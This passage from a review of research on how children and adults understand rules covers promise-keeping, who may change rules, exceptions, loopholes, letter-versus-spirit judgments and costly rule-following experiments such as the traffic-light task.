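Children have to learn that promises bind people, that the person who was promised something can release the one who promised it, and that some reasons for breaking a promise are better than others. Turiel's interviews had shown that preschoolers distinguish rules a teacher can lift from rules she can't, but toddlers can't follow interview questions. In the 2000s, psychologists therefore began to record what very young children do when somebody breaks a rule in front of them.

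### Daxing

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught German two- and three-year-olds simple games with made-up names. In one version of "daxing", the experimenter pushed a block across a board with a wooden bat until it fell into a gutter. The experimenter also tipped the board so that the block slid in, but treated this as a mistake. Then a puppet called Max said he was going to dax, and tipped the board. In the control games, the experimenter presented both actions as equally good, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something. Each of the 48 children played two control games and two games in which one action was treated as a mistake.

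The researchers called an objection normative if the child used the language of rules ("It does not go like this!") and imperative if the child only gave Max an order ("Take the stick!"). Three-year-olds made more normative objections when tipping the board was a mistake than when it wasn't. Two-year-olds didn't reliably do so, but when the researchers counted orders as well, children of both ages objected more to the mistake.

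In a second study, every child learned the game, and only Max's announcement varied. He said either that he would dax or that he would rather build, and then built with some blocks. Both age groups protested more when he had said he would dax, so they weren't objecting to building itself. They seemed to understand that the rules of a game apply only to people who are playing it.

*Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) offers a simpler explanation. Children may dislike surprises, and they may have learned that "No!" and "must" are "pushy words", which make other people change what they are doing. The paper suggests testing this by making the right and wrong actions equally familiar. The second study comes close to that test, because Max did the same familiar thing in both conditions. But a child could still be surprised that Max said he would dax and then did something else. The protests are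 therefore good evidence that young children notice when an action doesn't fit the game, but weaker evidence that they think Max has an obligation.

Surprise is less of a problem when children have to follow a rule themselves. In *Young children mostly keep, and expect others to keep, their promises*, Kanngiesser, Köymen and Tomasello (2017) tested 278 three- and five-year-olds. When a partner promised to share stickers and didn't, children of both ages protested and referred to the promise. In two further studies, children promised to finish a task, and the researchers then distracted them. They kept going longer than children who had made no promise and, in the last study, longer than children who had only heard a reminder to clean up, so the promise did more than bring the task to mind.

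### Who can change the rules

Children who think a rule binds everyone may also believe that nobody can change it, as Piaget expected of young children, or that only adults can. Hardecker, Schmidt and Tomasello (2017), in *Children's Developing Understanding of the Conventionality of Rules*, tested this with 240 German children in groups of three. Half of the groups invented games with marbles, blocks and ropes, and an adult taught the same games to the other half. Each child then met a puppet that broke a rule and later proposed changing the game.

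Children enforced rules they had invented about as often as rules they had learned from an adult. Among five-year-olds, 47% of those who had invented the game objected to the puppet's mistake, compared with 58% of those who had learned it from an adult, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among seven-year-olds, the figures were 59% and 60%. But five-year-olds were much more willing to change a game they had invented than one they had learned from an adult. On a scale from −2 (no changes) to 2 (changes allowed), they averaged 1.28 for their own games and 0.29 for an adult's. Seven-year-olds averaged 0.66 and 0.64.

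One of the puppet's four proposals, to let a player with broken arms play with his feet, was more like an exception than a new rule. Hardecker and colleagues averaged the answers to all four, but the table shows the percentage of children who clearly said yes to each.

| Proposed change | Age 5, taught | Age 5, invented | Age 7, taught | Age 7, invented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Add a pointless extra step | 45% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
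| Change the goal of the game | 42% | 72% | 29% | 38% |
| Change the goal because other children want to | 46% | 86% | 51% | 63% |
| Let a player with broken arms use his feet | 45% | 80% | 75% | 57% |

Five-year-olds who had learned the game from an adult were no more willing to help the injured player than to accept a pointless extra step. Seven-year-olds in the same position mostly refused to change the goal, but three-quarters would let the injured player use his feet. This suggests that older children pay more attention to whether there is a good reason to depart from a rule, but the evidence is tentative because the researchers didn't test the difference and each figure comes from about 60 children. Seven-year-olds were less willing to help the injured player when they had made the rules themselves. Hardecker and colleagues speculate that older children take agreements with each other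 more seriously, or are prouder of the rules they invent.

Zhao and Kushnir (2016), in *Children's Awareness of Authority to Change Rules in Various Social Contexts*, asked 69 American children aged four to seven who could change the rules of a sorting game. Participants watched videos of three friends sorting balls into baskets by the color of their stickers. When one of the friends had announced the rule, 77% of participants said that child could change it, but only 36% said another child could. When a mother had made the rule, 87% said she could change it, and fewer than 40% said either child they were asked about could.

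When the three friends had agreed on the rule, 75% of participants said that one of them could change it alone, though older children were less likely to say so. This is odd if the agreement makes the rule binding, because one person usually can't cancel an agreement among three. Zhao and Kushnir (2018), in *Young children consider individual authority and collective agreement*, found the same age difference, but it disappeared when they clarified how the group had reached its decision and that the decision was binding. Younger children may therefore understand what agreements do but have missed this one, since two of the friends in the 2016 videos only nodded.

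Guo, Li and Zhao (2024), in *Children consider "who" and "what" when reasoning about rule changes*, compared 154 Chinese children with the American children of the same ages. Both groups considered who had made the rule and whether the players had agreed on it. Chinese children were more likely to think an adult rule-maker's own child could change a game rule, but less likely to think a person could change a conventional rule. They seemed to mention consequences more often when explaining their answers.

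### Library books and dessert night

An exception leaves a rule in place instead of changing it for everyone. Bregant, Wellbery and Shaw (2019) studied exceptions more directly. *The Intuitive Jurisprudence of Punishment* (Bregant, 2018) describes four studies with children aged four to ten at a science museum in the American Midwest.

In the first study, 76 children heard that pupils may take home only four library books, because more won't fit in a backpack and might get lost or dirty. Anyone who takes more has to stay inside at recess. Timmy takes six, four for himself and two for a sick friend. In one version, he brings an extra-big backpack that holds them all. The children said whether Timmy should have to stay inside, and then whether he had broken the rule.

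Children in this study may have been reacting to how careful Timmy was, so another study kept his action the same and changed the reason for the rule. Some of the 99 children heard that the limit was meant to keep books clean, and others that it was meant to leave enough books for everyone. Taking six books for two children doesn't defeat the second purpose, since each child could have taken four.

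A further study, with 105 children, used a different rule. Timmy's parents want him to eat healthily, so they let him have dessert only once a week, on dessert night. The day after dessert night, he eats dessert at a friend's house. In one version of the story he had eaten dessert the night before, and in the other he had skipped it.

| What Timmy did | Purpose of the rule | Said he broke the rule | Would punish him |
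|---|---|---:|---:|
| Took six books without a special backpack | Defeated | 100% | 100% |
| Took six books in an extra-big backpack | Intact | 92% | 3% |
| Took six books when the limit was to keep books clean | Defeated | 100% | 100% |
| Took six books when the limit was to leave enough for others | Intact | 94% | 4% |
| Ate a second dessert that week | Defeated | 94% | 79% |
| Ate his only dessert that week a day late | Intact | 64% | 42% |

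In the library stories, nearly all the children said that Timmy had broken the rule, even when they wouldn't punish him. They distinguished breaking a rule from deserving punishment, at least when the story made the rule's purpose obvious. In the remaining study, 65 children heard that Timmy slipped near a puddle but the books stayed clean. They still disapproved much more when only luck had saved the books, so the difference doesn't depend on children imagining ruined books.

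The dessert results are less clear. Only 64% thought that Timmy had broken the rule by eating his single dessert one day late, and older children were less sure of this than younger ones. They may have thought that the real rule was "one dessert a week". Bregant suggests that some children may also have wondered whether the rule applied at a friend's house. But children who said that Timmy had definitely broken the rule were more lenient when he had skipped dessert the night before. On a scale from 0 (definitely no trouble) to 3 (definitely trouble), they averaged 1.64 when he had skipped it and 2.40 when he hadn't.

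Children may have judged Timmy more harshly here because he ate the dessert himself, whereas he took the extra books for a sick friend.

Older children distinguished the two kinds of breach more sharply. In the first library study, Bregant's estimates imply a gap in disapproval of about 1.9 points at age four and 2.7 at age ten, out of a possible 3. The gap widened because older children were both more lenient when Timmy had a big backpack and harsher when he didn't. In the dessert study, the estimates imply a gap of only 0.2 points at age four and 1.4 at age ten. (This assumes that a coefficient printed as −.020 should be −0.20, the only reading that fits the direction of the result.) The age trend in the dessert study narrowly missed statistical significance, so four-year-olds may barely distinguish the two cases, but this is far from certain.

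In all four studies, children were told what the rule was for. Adults often don't explain a rule's purpose, and a child who can use the purpose when someone states it may not be able to work it out alone.

### Good reasons for breaking a promise

Timmy's big backpack protects the library's books, so he can help his friend without defeating the rule's purpose. In other cases, a person has to sacrifice one good thing for another. In *Young children's understanding of justifications for breaking a promise* (2021), Kanngiesser, Mammen and Tomasello compared promises broken to help someone with promises broken to play with someone. Among 65 German children, five-year-olds looked more favorably on breaking a promise in order to help, while three-year-olds looked more favorably on breaking one in order to play. In an earlier study of 80 children who eventually broke their own promises, three-year-olds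 mostly justified this by pointing to something that had happened, while five-year-olds also mentioned social norms.

Leon Li and Michael Tomasello tested 64 American three- and five-year-olds and found that even at these ages children think some excuses for breaking a promise are better than others, according to Medical Xpress' *Children as young as 3 to 5 recognize broken promises* (2023). Three-year-olds therefore seem to know that breaking a promise requires a reason, but they may disagree with older children about which reasons are good.

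### Loopholes

Unlike Timmy, who breaks the letter of a rule but respects its purpose, a child who uses a loophole obeys the letter but not the purpose. For example, English pupils who had to keep off a grass sports field walked along its edge with one foot on the grass and one on the tarmac, according to *All the fun stuff, the teachers say, 'that's dangerous!'*, a review of research on school play.

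Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) surveyed 260 parents about 425 children and found that loopholes were common in daily life. They proposed that people use loopholes when they don't want to do what someone asks but feel pressure to cooperate. *Learning Loopholes* later reported four studies of 733 participants in the United States. Loopholes first appeared at around age five or six. Children aged four to ten expected a loophole to get a child into less trouble than refusing, and those aged five to ten expected other children to use loopholes more when their goals conflicted with the request. Children also got better at inventing loopholes with age. An experiment in *Loopholes* found that children increasingly distinguished loopholes from open refusal between the ages of four and ten.

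Children expect less trouble for using a loophole than for refusing, even though the adult doesn't get what they wanted either way. This suggests that children think the letter of a request matters, not only its purpose. But they may simply expect the adult to be unsure whether the child misunderstood. Scientific American's *Let Kids Be 'Little Lawyers'* notes that some apparent loopholes are honest misunderstandings. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking children how much trouble a child would be in after admitting to misunderstanding on purpose.

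### Why older children draw a sharper line

Older children may be better at understanding what a rule-maker wants, or they may have seen more exceptions, such as a parent moving dessert night because of a birthday.

Children's use of loopholes supports the first explanation, because a child who uses one on purpose has to know both what the adult said and what the adult meant. The growing harshness in the first library study also fits, since a child who gives more weight to a rule's purpose should become stricter about acts that defeat it and more lenient about acts that don't. But the stories stated the purpose outright, so getting better at guessing what rule-makers want can't explain the change by itself. Older children must also have been better at applying the purpose, or have cared about it more.

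The evidence for the role of experience comes mainly from studies of rule changes. Five-year-olds became much more willing to change a rule after a few minutes of inventing a game, which can hardly have improved their general understanding of other people's intentions. Differences between Chinese and American children of the same age also suggest that upbringing matters. But neither result shows that experience teaches children to recognize exceptions. Four-year-olds presumably know more about dessert than about library limits, yet they seem to have drawn the distinction less clearly in the dessert story.

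Comparing age groups won't settle the question, because children gain both experience and understanding as they grow. Researchers could instead teach four-year-olds an unfamiliar rule without explaining its purpose. Some children would watch the rule-maker allow the same exception several times, while others would get help working out what the rule-maker wanted. Both groups would then judge a new kind of exception. If understanding intentions matters most, the second group should do better. If children mainly learn exceptions one at a time, neither group should do well on the new exception, but the first should recognize the one it had watched.

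## The letter and the spirit of a rule, from the 2010s

Nearly all the children who heard about Timmy's six library books said that he had broken the rule, including those who wouldn't punish him. Researchers studying adults have asked whether an act breaks a rule if it doesn't undermine the rule's purpose. Legal philosophers had argued about this since 1958, when H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated it in the *Harvard Law Review*.

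Hart's example was a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. He granted that people could disagree about whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars, and he thought judges should settle such cases by considering what society is trying to achieve. But an ordinary car is plainly a vehicle, so anyone who understands the words can see that the rule forbids it.

Fuller replied that even the clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is in working order, so it is as much a vehicle as any car, but Fuller thought the rule against vehicles obviously didn't apply to it. If the rule exists to keep visitors safe, it applies to ordinary cars because they are dangerous, and a truck on a pedestal isn't.

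The example was part of a dispute about law in general. Hart was a legal positivist, meaning he thought people could find out what the law is without deciding what would be morally right. Fuller thought the two questions were inseparable, because rules have morally good purposes and nobody can apply a rule without considering its purpose. No survey can show who was right about the nature of law, but they also seem to have disagreed about how people actually apply rules. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, argued that this part of the dispute needed experiments.

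### No shoes in the house

The usual experiment varies separately whether an act breaks the letter of a rule and whether it defeats its purpose, which gives four kinds of case. Engelmann and colleagues used it with eight rules, including Mary's ban on shoes, and wrote three examples of each kind for every rule. For each of the 96 cases, 119 participants had up to eight seconds to answer the question "Did this person violate the rule?" The table's examples are Mary's guests, but its percentages of yes answers are averages across all eight rules.

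| | Purpose defeated | Purpose intact |
|---|---|---|
| **Letter broken** | A guest in muddy sneakers dirties the carpets: 95% | A guest in new sneakers leaves the floor clean: 65% |
| **Letter followed** | A barefoot guest with a bleeding toe stains the carpets: 26% | A barefoot guest keeps the carpet clean: 4% |

Breaking the letter raised the share of yes answers by 61 percentage points when the purpose was intact and by 69 when it wasn't. Defeating the purpose raised it by 22 points when the guest followed the letter and by 30 when the guest broke it. The wording therefore mattered more than twice as much as the purpose, as Hart would have expected. But when the guest broke the letter and the purpose was intact, about a third of the answers cleared the guest, which counts against the view that clear wording settles the matter.

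Rewording the question made little difference to the answers. When the researchers asked another 124 people whether the person in each case had complied with the rule, 28% of answers were yes when the person had broken only the letter of the rule, and 73% were yes when the person had defeated only its purpose.

### Speeding and parking

An earlier set of studies by Garcia and colleagues looked at culpability, meaning how far people deserve blame. They asked American adults to imagine breaking a traffic or parking law and to say whether this was legal, whether it violated the law's intention, and whether they should get a ticket. They used the ticket question to measure culpability, although it is really about punishment. The speeding study had 81 participants, the one about parking lines had 61, and the one about disabled parking had 60. Each participant read only one of the two cases in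 their study.

| What the participant imagined doing | Illegal | Violated the intention | Should get a ticket |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Driving at 57 mph where the limit is 55 | 75% | 40% | 0% |
| Driving at 87 mph where the limit is 55 | 90% | 100% | 88% |
| Parking over the line next to a wall | 87% | 52% | 52% |
| Parking over the line into another space | 93% | 97% | 97% |
| Using a disabled space while disabled, in a friend's car without the required plate | 83% | 37% | 57% |
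| Using a disabled space while not disabled, in a car with the required plate | 23% | 80% | 33% |

The parking cases are the best evidence that purpose matters, because both cars are over the line but only one is in another driver's way. The speeding cases are less informative because the driver going 87, who defeats the purpose of the limit, also exceeds it by 32 miles per hour, compared with 2 for the driver going 57.

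Garcia and colleagues concluded that violating the spirit of a law matters most for culpability. The disabled-parking cases, which set letter against spirit, don't support this. More people would ticket the disabled driver without the plate than the driver who had the plate but no disability, although with 30 people in each group the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The cases do show that some people would punish an act they know is legal if it defeats the purpose of the law.

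In two further studies, participants rated how far an act violated a law's intention and how culpable the person was. The two ratings were positively correlated for speeding, unreported income and fishing over the limit, whether participants imagined themselves or someone else committing the act. They were also positively correlated for a real case in Georgia, where a homeowner shot dead a man with Alzheimer's disease who came to his door at night. But someone who already wants to punish the homeowner may decide for that reason that he violated the law's intention, so these correlations don't show that people use a law's purpose to decide whether to punish.

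### Denying that a rule was broken

A quarter of those who imagined driving at 57 called it legal, although they had just read that anyone driving over 55 was breaking the law. They may have misread the question. Turri and Blouw offered another explanation for such answers. They found that many people denied that blameless rule-breakers, such as Doreen with her faulty speedometer, had broken the rule.

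Turri and Blouw call this "excuse validation". On their account, people know Doreen was speeding, but saying that she broke the rule sounds like an accusation, so they say she didn't. If they are right, a question that looks purely factual partly measures blame, and more people may have thought that the guest in new sneakers had violated Mary's rule than the 65% who said so.

Some evidence suggests that this does not extend to every law. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* cites a study in which American adults ignored a person's intentions when judging violations of laws with an arbitrary threshold, such as speed limits and the age of consent. They took more account of intentions for offenses without such a threshold, such as reckless driving. This is hard to reconcile with the answers about Doreen, who broke a speed limit. The two results might be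 compatible if people ignore a driver's intentions but take a broken speedometer into account, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Dogs in a restaurant

In their first study, Struchiner and colleagues used Schauer's rule against dogs in a restaurant. They told 272 volunteers that the owner had introduced the rule after a customer's dog ran around barking, to spare other customers the nuisance. Each participant then read four of eight stories, said whether the customer in each had broken the rule, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the thing the customer brought was a dog and whether it bothered anyone.

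| What the customer brought | Was a dog | Bothered customers | Broke the rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dog in a pig costume | 5.8 | 4.7 | 98% |
| Misbehaved dog | 6.3 | 4.9 | 96% |
| Quiet dog in a purse | 6.1 | 2.6 | 90% |
| Guide dog | 6.5 | 2.5 | 48% |
| Stuffed dog | 5.0 | 3.1 | 44% |
| Robot dog | 2.3 | 4.6 | 27% |
| Cat | 1.7 | 3.8 | 23% |
| Goldfish | 1.4 | 2.2 | 7% |

Participants were more likely to say that a customer had broken the rule if they thought the thing was a dog or a nuisance. But these judgments don't explain why 90% said so about the quiet dog and only 48% about the guide dog, since both are dogs and participants thought both bothered people very little. Perhaps they excused the blind customer because she needed her dog, while the customer with the purse was sneaking hers in. They may also have known that many places have to admit guide dogs.

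A second study, with 200 volunteers and four rules, used the same four kinds of case as Engelmann and colleagues. Participants had an estimated 62% chance of calling an act a violation when it broke only the letter of the rule, and a 22% chance when it defeated only the rule's purpose. These figures are very close to the later ones, even though the participants were mostly Brazilian and read the stories in Portuguese. About half of them had some legal training, and their answers followed the same pattern.

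In both studies, participants answered extra questions about each act, which might have made them think harder about the wording than usual. So in a third study, Struchiner and colleagues asked one group whether the person broke the rule, another whether the person did what its wording forbade, and another whether the person deserved blame. They also wrote 24 borderline cases for this study, such as one in which a law forbids texting while driving and a man causes an accident while dictating a text message. Across the cases, judgments that someone had broken the rule correlated about as strongly with judgments of blame (.61) as with judgments about the wording (.55).

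Two of the stories show how blame and wording can offset each other. In one about drink-driving, participants blamed the person heavily (6.71 out of 7) but mostly didn't think he had done what the wording forbade (2.67). In one about eating in class, they thought the person had done what the wording forbade (6.22) but hardly blamed him (1.80). Agreement that the person broke the rule was almost identical in the two stories, at 3.90 and 3.87.

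The fourth study used clear cases again and varied whether participants also judged if the person was morally blameworthy. The figures show, on a scale from 1 to 7, how strongly participants agreed that the person had broken the rule.

| | No question about blame | Question about blame |
|---|---:|---:|
| Broke only the letter | 3.46 | 4.58 |
| Defeated only the purpose | 3.54 | 3.45 |

Struchiner and colleagues concluded that people give more weight to morality when they judge a rule spontaneously, and more weight to the text when they analyze the case. But they varied the questions, not the time people had to think, so the study doesn't show that quick judgments differ from slow ones.

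Excuse validation explains the top row of the table well, because participants who can say separately that a guest in clean shoes did nothing wrong no longer have to deny that he broke the rule. It explains the bottom row less well. If participants were calling the guest with dirty feet a rule-breaker because they had no other way to blame him, a separate question about blame should have lowered the rating, but the rating barely changed.

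Engelmann and colleagues did not ask about blame, and their participants still gave more weight to a rule's wording than to its purpose. The difference may come from their design. Someone who repeatedly judges all four kinds of case will soon notice that a rule's wording and its purpose can differ, but each participant in the fourth Brazilian study saw only one kind.

### Fifteen countries and a coordination game

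*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen et al., 2022) examines whether the preference for the letter holds more widely. It reports a survey experiment in 15 countries, and its studies had 5,794 participants in total. In one scenario, described in Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023), a law meant to prevent accidents punishes any driver whose breath contains a trace of alcohol. One driver breaks the letter of the law because she has used mouthwash, while another has taken ecstasy, which is dangerous but doesn't show up on a breathalyzer.

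Overall, people relied more on the letter than on the spirit. This tendency was much stronger in some countries than in others, because the influence of moral approval or disapproval on judgments varied. Legal experts were more likely than lay people to set their moral opinion of the act aside, so they kept closer to the text.

The team also tested why people might prefer a rule's text to its purpose. In a game for two players who couldn't communicate, an incentive to give the same answer made people follow the literal meaning more closely. The percentages from Engelmann and colleagues show how this could work. Suppose a player earns money for matching a random participant's answer. Saying that the guest in new sneakers violated the rule will match 65% of the time, and saying that the guest with the bleeding toe didn't violate it will match 74% of the time. To earn the most, even a player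 who personally judges by purpose should give the literal answer both times.

By itself, this calculation favors whatever most people already think, so it would push players towards purpose in a community where most people judged by purpose. In Hannikainen's explanation, literal meaning also gives people with different moral views an obvious point of agreement. Two players may disagree about how much a stained carpet matters but still agree on what counts as a shoe. Judges and citizens have the same reason to prefer the text, since they have to predict each other's readings of a law without discussing every case.

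### Purpose or moral approval

In most of these stories the rule has a decent purpose, so a person who defeats that purpose usually also does something bad. When people call the guest with the bleeding toe a rule-breaker, they may be thinking of what Mary wanted, or they may just disapprove of staining someone's carpet.

*Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023) opens with the case of Roderick Jones, an Australian who applied for Irish citizenship. The law required a year of "continuous residence", and in 2019 the High Court of Ireland held that this ruled out even a day trip abroad. The Court of Appeal called that reading "overly literal" and allowed up to six weeks of travel, but didn't state whether it was following the lawmakers' aim or its own sense of what was reasonable.

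To separate the two, Flanagan and colleagues invented rules with evil purposes. Some of their 127 law students read about a king who sets a speed limit to make the roads safer, and others about a king who sets the same limit to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. The students rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a person had violated the rule. The table gives the averages for four such rules.

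| What the person did | Good purpose | Evil purpose |
|---|---:|---:|
| Broke the letter and defeated the purpose | 6.25 | 4.78 |
| Broke only the letter | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Defeated only the purpose | 3.96 | 2.30 |
| Neither | 1.62 | 1.83 |

Defeating a rule's good purpose raised the ratings by about two points, but defeating an evil one made no statistically significant difference. If people were deferring to whoever made the rule, defeating either purpose should have raised the ratings. Breaking the letter mattered for both good and evil rules. When the purpose was intact, participants were no more willing to excuse someone who broke the wording of an evil rule than of a good one.

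A second study, with 168 students, kept the rules' purposes good and varied whether the person behaved decently in a way irrelevant to those purposes. In one story, a blind person takes a well-behaved guide dog into a restaurant where a city ordinance forbids dogs. The owner looks after the dog properly in one version, and in the other the dog is in an uncomfortable carrier after an operation. Across four stories, average agreement that the person had broken the rule was 2.60 for decent people and 4.37 for blameworthy ones. Neither the letter nor the purpose of the rule can explain this difference, because the owner's treatment of the dog doesn't affect whether a dog is in the restaurant or how much it disturbs diners.

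Participants may have denied that the caring owner broke the ordinance because they didn't want to accuse her, which is known as excuse validation. To test this, Flanagan and colleagues asked 213 people separately whether the person broke the rule and whether the person did wrong. When someone broke only the letter of the rule, the ratings were 4.06 for the decent version and 4.74 for the blameworthy one. The gap was much smaller than before, but the comparison is rough because the participants and the wording of the questions had also changed. Excuse validation seems to explain part of the effect but not all of it.

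Blame had less influence on the ratings of people who followed a rule's letter but defeated its purpose. In both studies, these ratings hardly differed between decent and blameworthy people, so a bad character doesn't seem to make others judge that such a person broke the rule.

Flanagan and colleagues also tested the effect of time, which Struchiner and colleagues had not varied. In one experiment, 359 people read short versions of eight rules, including Mary's. Half had to answer within four seconds, and the others had to wait before answering. Across the two experiments that varied time, people departed from the literal meaning more under time pressure than after a delay. The researchers infer that police officers and others who must decide quickly will rely more on their own moral values.

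### Why hard cases take longer

The 65% for the guest in new sneakers doesn't show whether individual participants were sure or torn. Response times can help show which, because people who are sure should answer as quickly in this case as in an easy one.

Engelmann and colleagues analyzed the times with a drift diffusion model, which psychologists developed to study simple decisions made under time pressure. The model treats a decision as a marker moving between two boundaries, here "yes" and "no". The marker drifts as the person takes in evidence, with some random wobble, and the person answers when it reaches a boundary. The researchers estimate four parameters from the answers and the times:

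- The drift rate, *v*, is the average speed and direction of the marker. It is positive if the evidence favors "yes" and close to zero if the evidence is weak or conflicting.
- The boundary separation, *a*, is the distance between the boundaries. A cautious person sets them further apart and needs more evidence before answering.
- The starting point, *z*, runs from 0 at "no" to 1 at "yes", so 0.5 means that the person begins without a bias.
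- The non-decision time, *t*, covers reading the case and pressing the key.

In the first experiment, the boundary separation was 3.16, the starting point was 0.53, and the non-decision time was a little over a second. The kinds of case differed mainly in drift rate.

| Case | Median time | Drift rate | Said the rule was violated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Letter broken, purpose defeated | 2.31 s | 1.02 | 95% |
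| Only the letter broken | 3.00 s | 0.24 | 65% |
| Only the purpose defeated | 2.66 s | −0.51 | 26% |
| Neither | 2.29 s | −1.18 | 4% |

In the standard form of the model, the chance of a "yes" is

(1 − e^(−2*vza*)) / (1 − e^(−2*va*)).

With the estimates above, this gives 97%, 71%, 19% and 3%, from the top of the table down. The actual percentages are somewhat closer to 50%, probably because people and rules vary around the averages. But the same boundaries and starting point, with different drift rates, come close to reproducing all four.

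People therefore took longer over conflicting cases mainly because the letter and the purpose of the rule supported different answers, and many participants were apparently torn between them. If every participant had applied one or the other with complete confidence, they should have judged new sneakers as quickly as muddy ones.

In both experiments, people began with a small bias towards finding a violation. Their starting point was slightly closer to "yes" when the question was whether the person had broken the rule. A general preference for saying yes doesn't explain this, because the starting point was 0.46, slightly closer to "no", when Engelmann and colleagues asked whether the person had complied.

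A further experiment, with 121 people, varied how common the conflicting cases were. People took 822 milliseconds longer over conflicting cases than over easy ones when a sixth of the cases were conflicting, and 395 milliseconds longer when five-sixths were. The boundaries were further apart when conflicting cases were rare (3.56 against 3.14), so people were more cautious, but the drift rates for those cases stayed about the same. This counts against the idea that people are slow only because a bleeding toe is an unexpected way to dirty a carpet, since the surprise should wear off when most cases are like that.

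The response times also complicate the claim that people think of a rule's spirit before its letter. In the first experiment, when someone had broken only the letter of the rule, participants who gave the literal answer, that he had violated it, responded 473 milliseconds faster than those who said he hadn't. Flanagan and colleagues have better evidence about the effect of time pressure, because they randomly assigned people to answer quickly or slowly. But their result is an average, so it doesn't imply that everyone thinks of the rule's purpose first.

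### Working out what a rule is for

In most of these experiments, participants read what the rule was for, but people in real disputes often have to work it out. John Yates, an American fisherman caught with undersized fish, had a crew member throw them overboard and was convicted under a law against destroying any "tangible object". A fish is a tangible object, but critics of the conviction said the law was meant to stop people from covering up financial fraud. The Supreme Court eventually sided with Yates, and the main opinion took a similar view of the law's purpose.

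Legal scholars disagree about what determines a law's purpose. Some say it is what the lawmakers originally intended, and others say it is the goal that would best justify the law morally. de Almeida, Knobe and colleagues (2022), in *Purposes in Law and in Life*, add the possibility that it is whatever people currently use the law for. They had noticed that people judge the purpose of objects this way. If a community stops drinking through certain metal tubes and starts using them only as wind chimes, people tend to say the tubes are for making sounds.

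Their first study had 145 American participants. In one story, Lord Bacon finds land mines on his estate and makes a rule fining trespassers, so that his poor neighbors won't get hurt. Over the years he comes to despise the poor, and keeps the rule only so that nobody but nobles will enter. In other versions he builds a wall instead of making a rule. Other stories begin with a bad goal and end with a good one. Participants rated how much they agreed that each goal was the purpose of the rule or wall.

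Across four studies, some with lawyers, people judged purposes mainly by current practice, and gave less weight to the original intention or to which goal was morally better. They judged the purposes of rules and physical objects in the same way. But in the Lord Bacon story, Bacon made the rule himself and later changed his mind, so his current intention always matches the current practice. We therefore can't tell from the story what people would say if his neighbors or a judge had started using the rule for something he never wanted.

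This can be reconciled with the finding that only good purposes affect violation judgments, because someone can recognize that a rule has an evil purpose without caring whether anyone defeats that purpose. People may decide what Lord Bacon's rule is for without moral considerations, and then use moral judgment to decide whether defeating its purpose counts as breaking the rule.

Once people know a rule's purpose, they can also deliberately defeat that purpose while keeping to the rule's wording. Bridgers and colleagues, who surveyed parents about children's loopholes, also studied adults. Engelmann and colleagues cite them for the finding that people think some loopholes undermine a rule's spirit. One example is the driver who uses a disabled plate without being disabled. Only 23% of participants called this illegal, but 80% said it violated the law's intention.

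### Broken but acceptable

Most participants called driving at 57 illegal, but none of them thought it deserved a ticket. Likewise, the 65% for new sneakers doesn't mean that people object to the act. Some people also say that someone didn't break a rule as a way to express approval, even if they see a breach.

Struchiner and colleagues describe two ways to understand those denials. People may think that the wording alone determines whether someone broke a rule, but find it hard to say that a person broke it when that person did nothing wrong. Or the ordinary idea of a rule may include both its wording and its purpose, so that someone who respects the purpose hasn't broken the rule in the full sense. When people could answer separately about right and wrong, blame still had an effect, though a smaller one, which suggests that the first account is incomplete. This doesn't establish the second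 account, because mistreating a guide dog has nothing to do with the purpose of the ordinance.

Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by asking separately whether the person broke the rule and whether the act was acceptable. They would also need cases where respecting the rule's purpose isn't the best thing to do. Struchiner and colleagues describe an ambulance driving through Hart's park to reach a patient. Like the firefighter in Mary's house, the ambulance breaks the letter of the rule and works against its purpose, since it makes an accident in the park more likely. The two-by-two design therefore groups it with the muddy sneakers, although hardly anyone would want to keep it out of the park.

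## Following a rule for its own sake, from the 2010s

Mary's ban on shoes has an obvious purpose, and so do most of the rules in the studies of letter and spirit. Since the 2010s, economists have studied what people do when a rule has no apparent purpose and following it costs them money. They measure rule-conformity, or whether people follow a rule themselves, instead of asking them to judge someone else. Breaking such a rule clearly leads to a better outcome, so people who follow it anyway seem to fit the constraint view.

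### Waiting at an imaginary red light

The best-known test is the traffic-light task, which Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2016) introduced in *Norms Make Preferences Social*. Participants move a stick figure past five red lights on a computer screen. The figure stops at each light, which turns green after five seconds, but the participant can press a button to walk on sooner. Everyone starts with €8 and loses €0.08 per second. Walking uses up about €2, so someone who ignores the lights keeps about €6, while someone who waits at all five keeps about €4. Participants read in the instructions that "The rule is to wait at each stop light until it turns green." There is no penalty for breaking it.

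Of the participants who read this rule, 62.5% waited at every light. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov gave another 48 people instructions that described the lights without mentioning a rule, and only 12.5% of them waited as long. Some of the waiting therefore comes from the habit of stopping at red lights, but much more of it comes from being told there is a rule.

In this task, respecting the rule costs participants a third of what they could earn. On a questionnaire, people can say they respect rules without giving up any money, and saying so makes them look good. Following the rule in the task also helps nobody, so generosity gives participants no reason to wait. In most vignettes, by contrast, breaking the rule harms or annoys someone, so a participant who objects may care about that person and not about the rule.

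*A Portable Method of Eliciting Respect for Social Norms* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2018) replaced traffic lights with a ball-division task, because people in different countries may have learned different attitudes to traffic lights. Participants drag balls one by one into a yellow bucket, which pays 10 cents per ball, or a blue one, which pays 5 cents. The rule is to use the blue bucket, so with 100 balls, a participant who always follows it earns $5 instead of $10. Among 1,090 people in Canada, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey and the United States, many put every ball in the blue bucket and many others put every ball in the yellow one.

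### Four motives

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, distinguish four motives for following a rule: respect for the rule itself, incentives such as fines, social expectations (beliefs about what others do and what they approve of), and concern for others. They ran four sets of experiments with 14,034 participants, most of them Americans recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk between 2014 and 2018. They first removed as many of these motives as they could, then restored some of them in later experiments.

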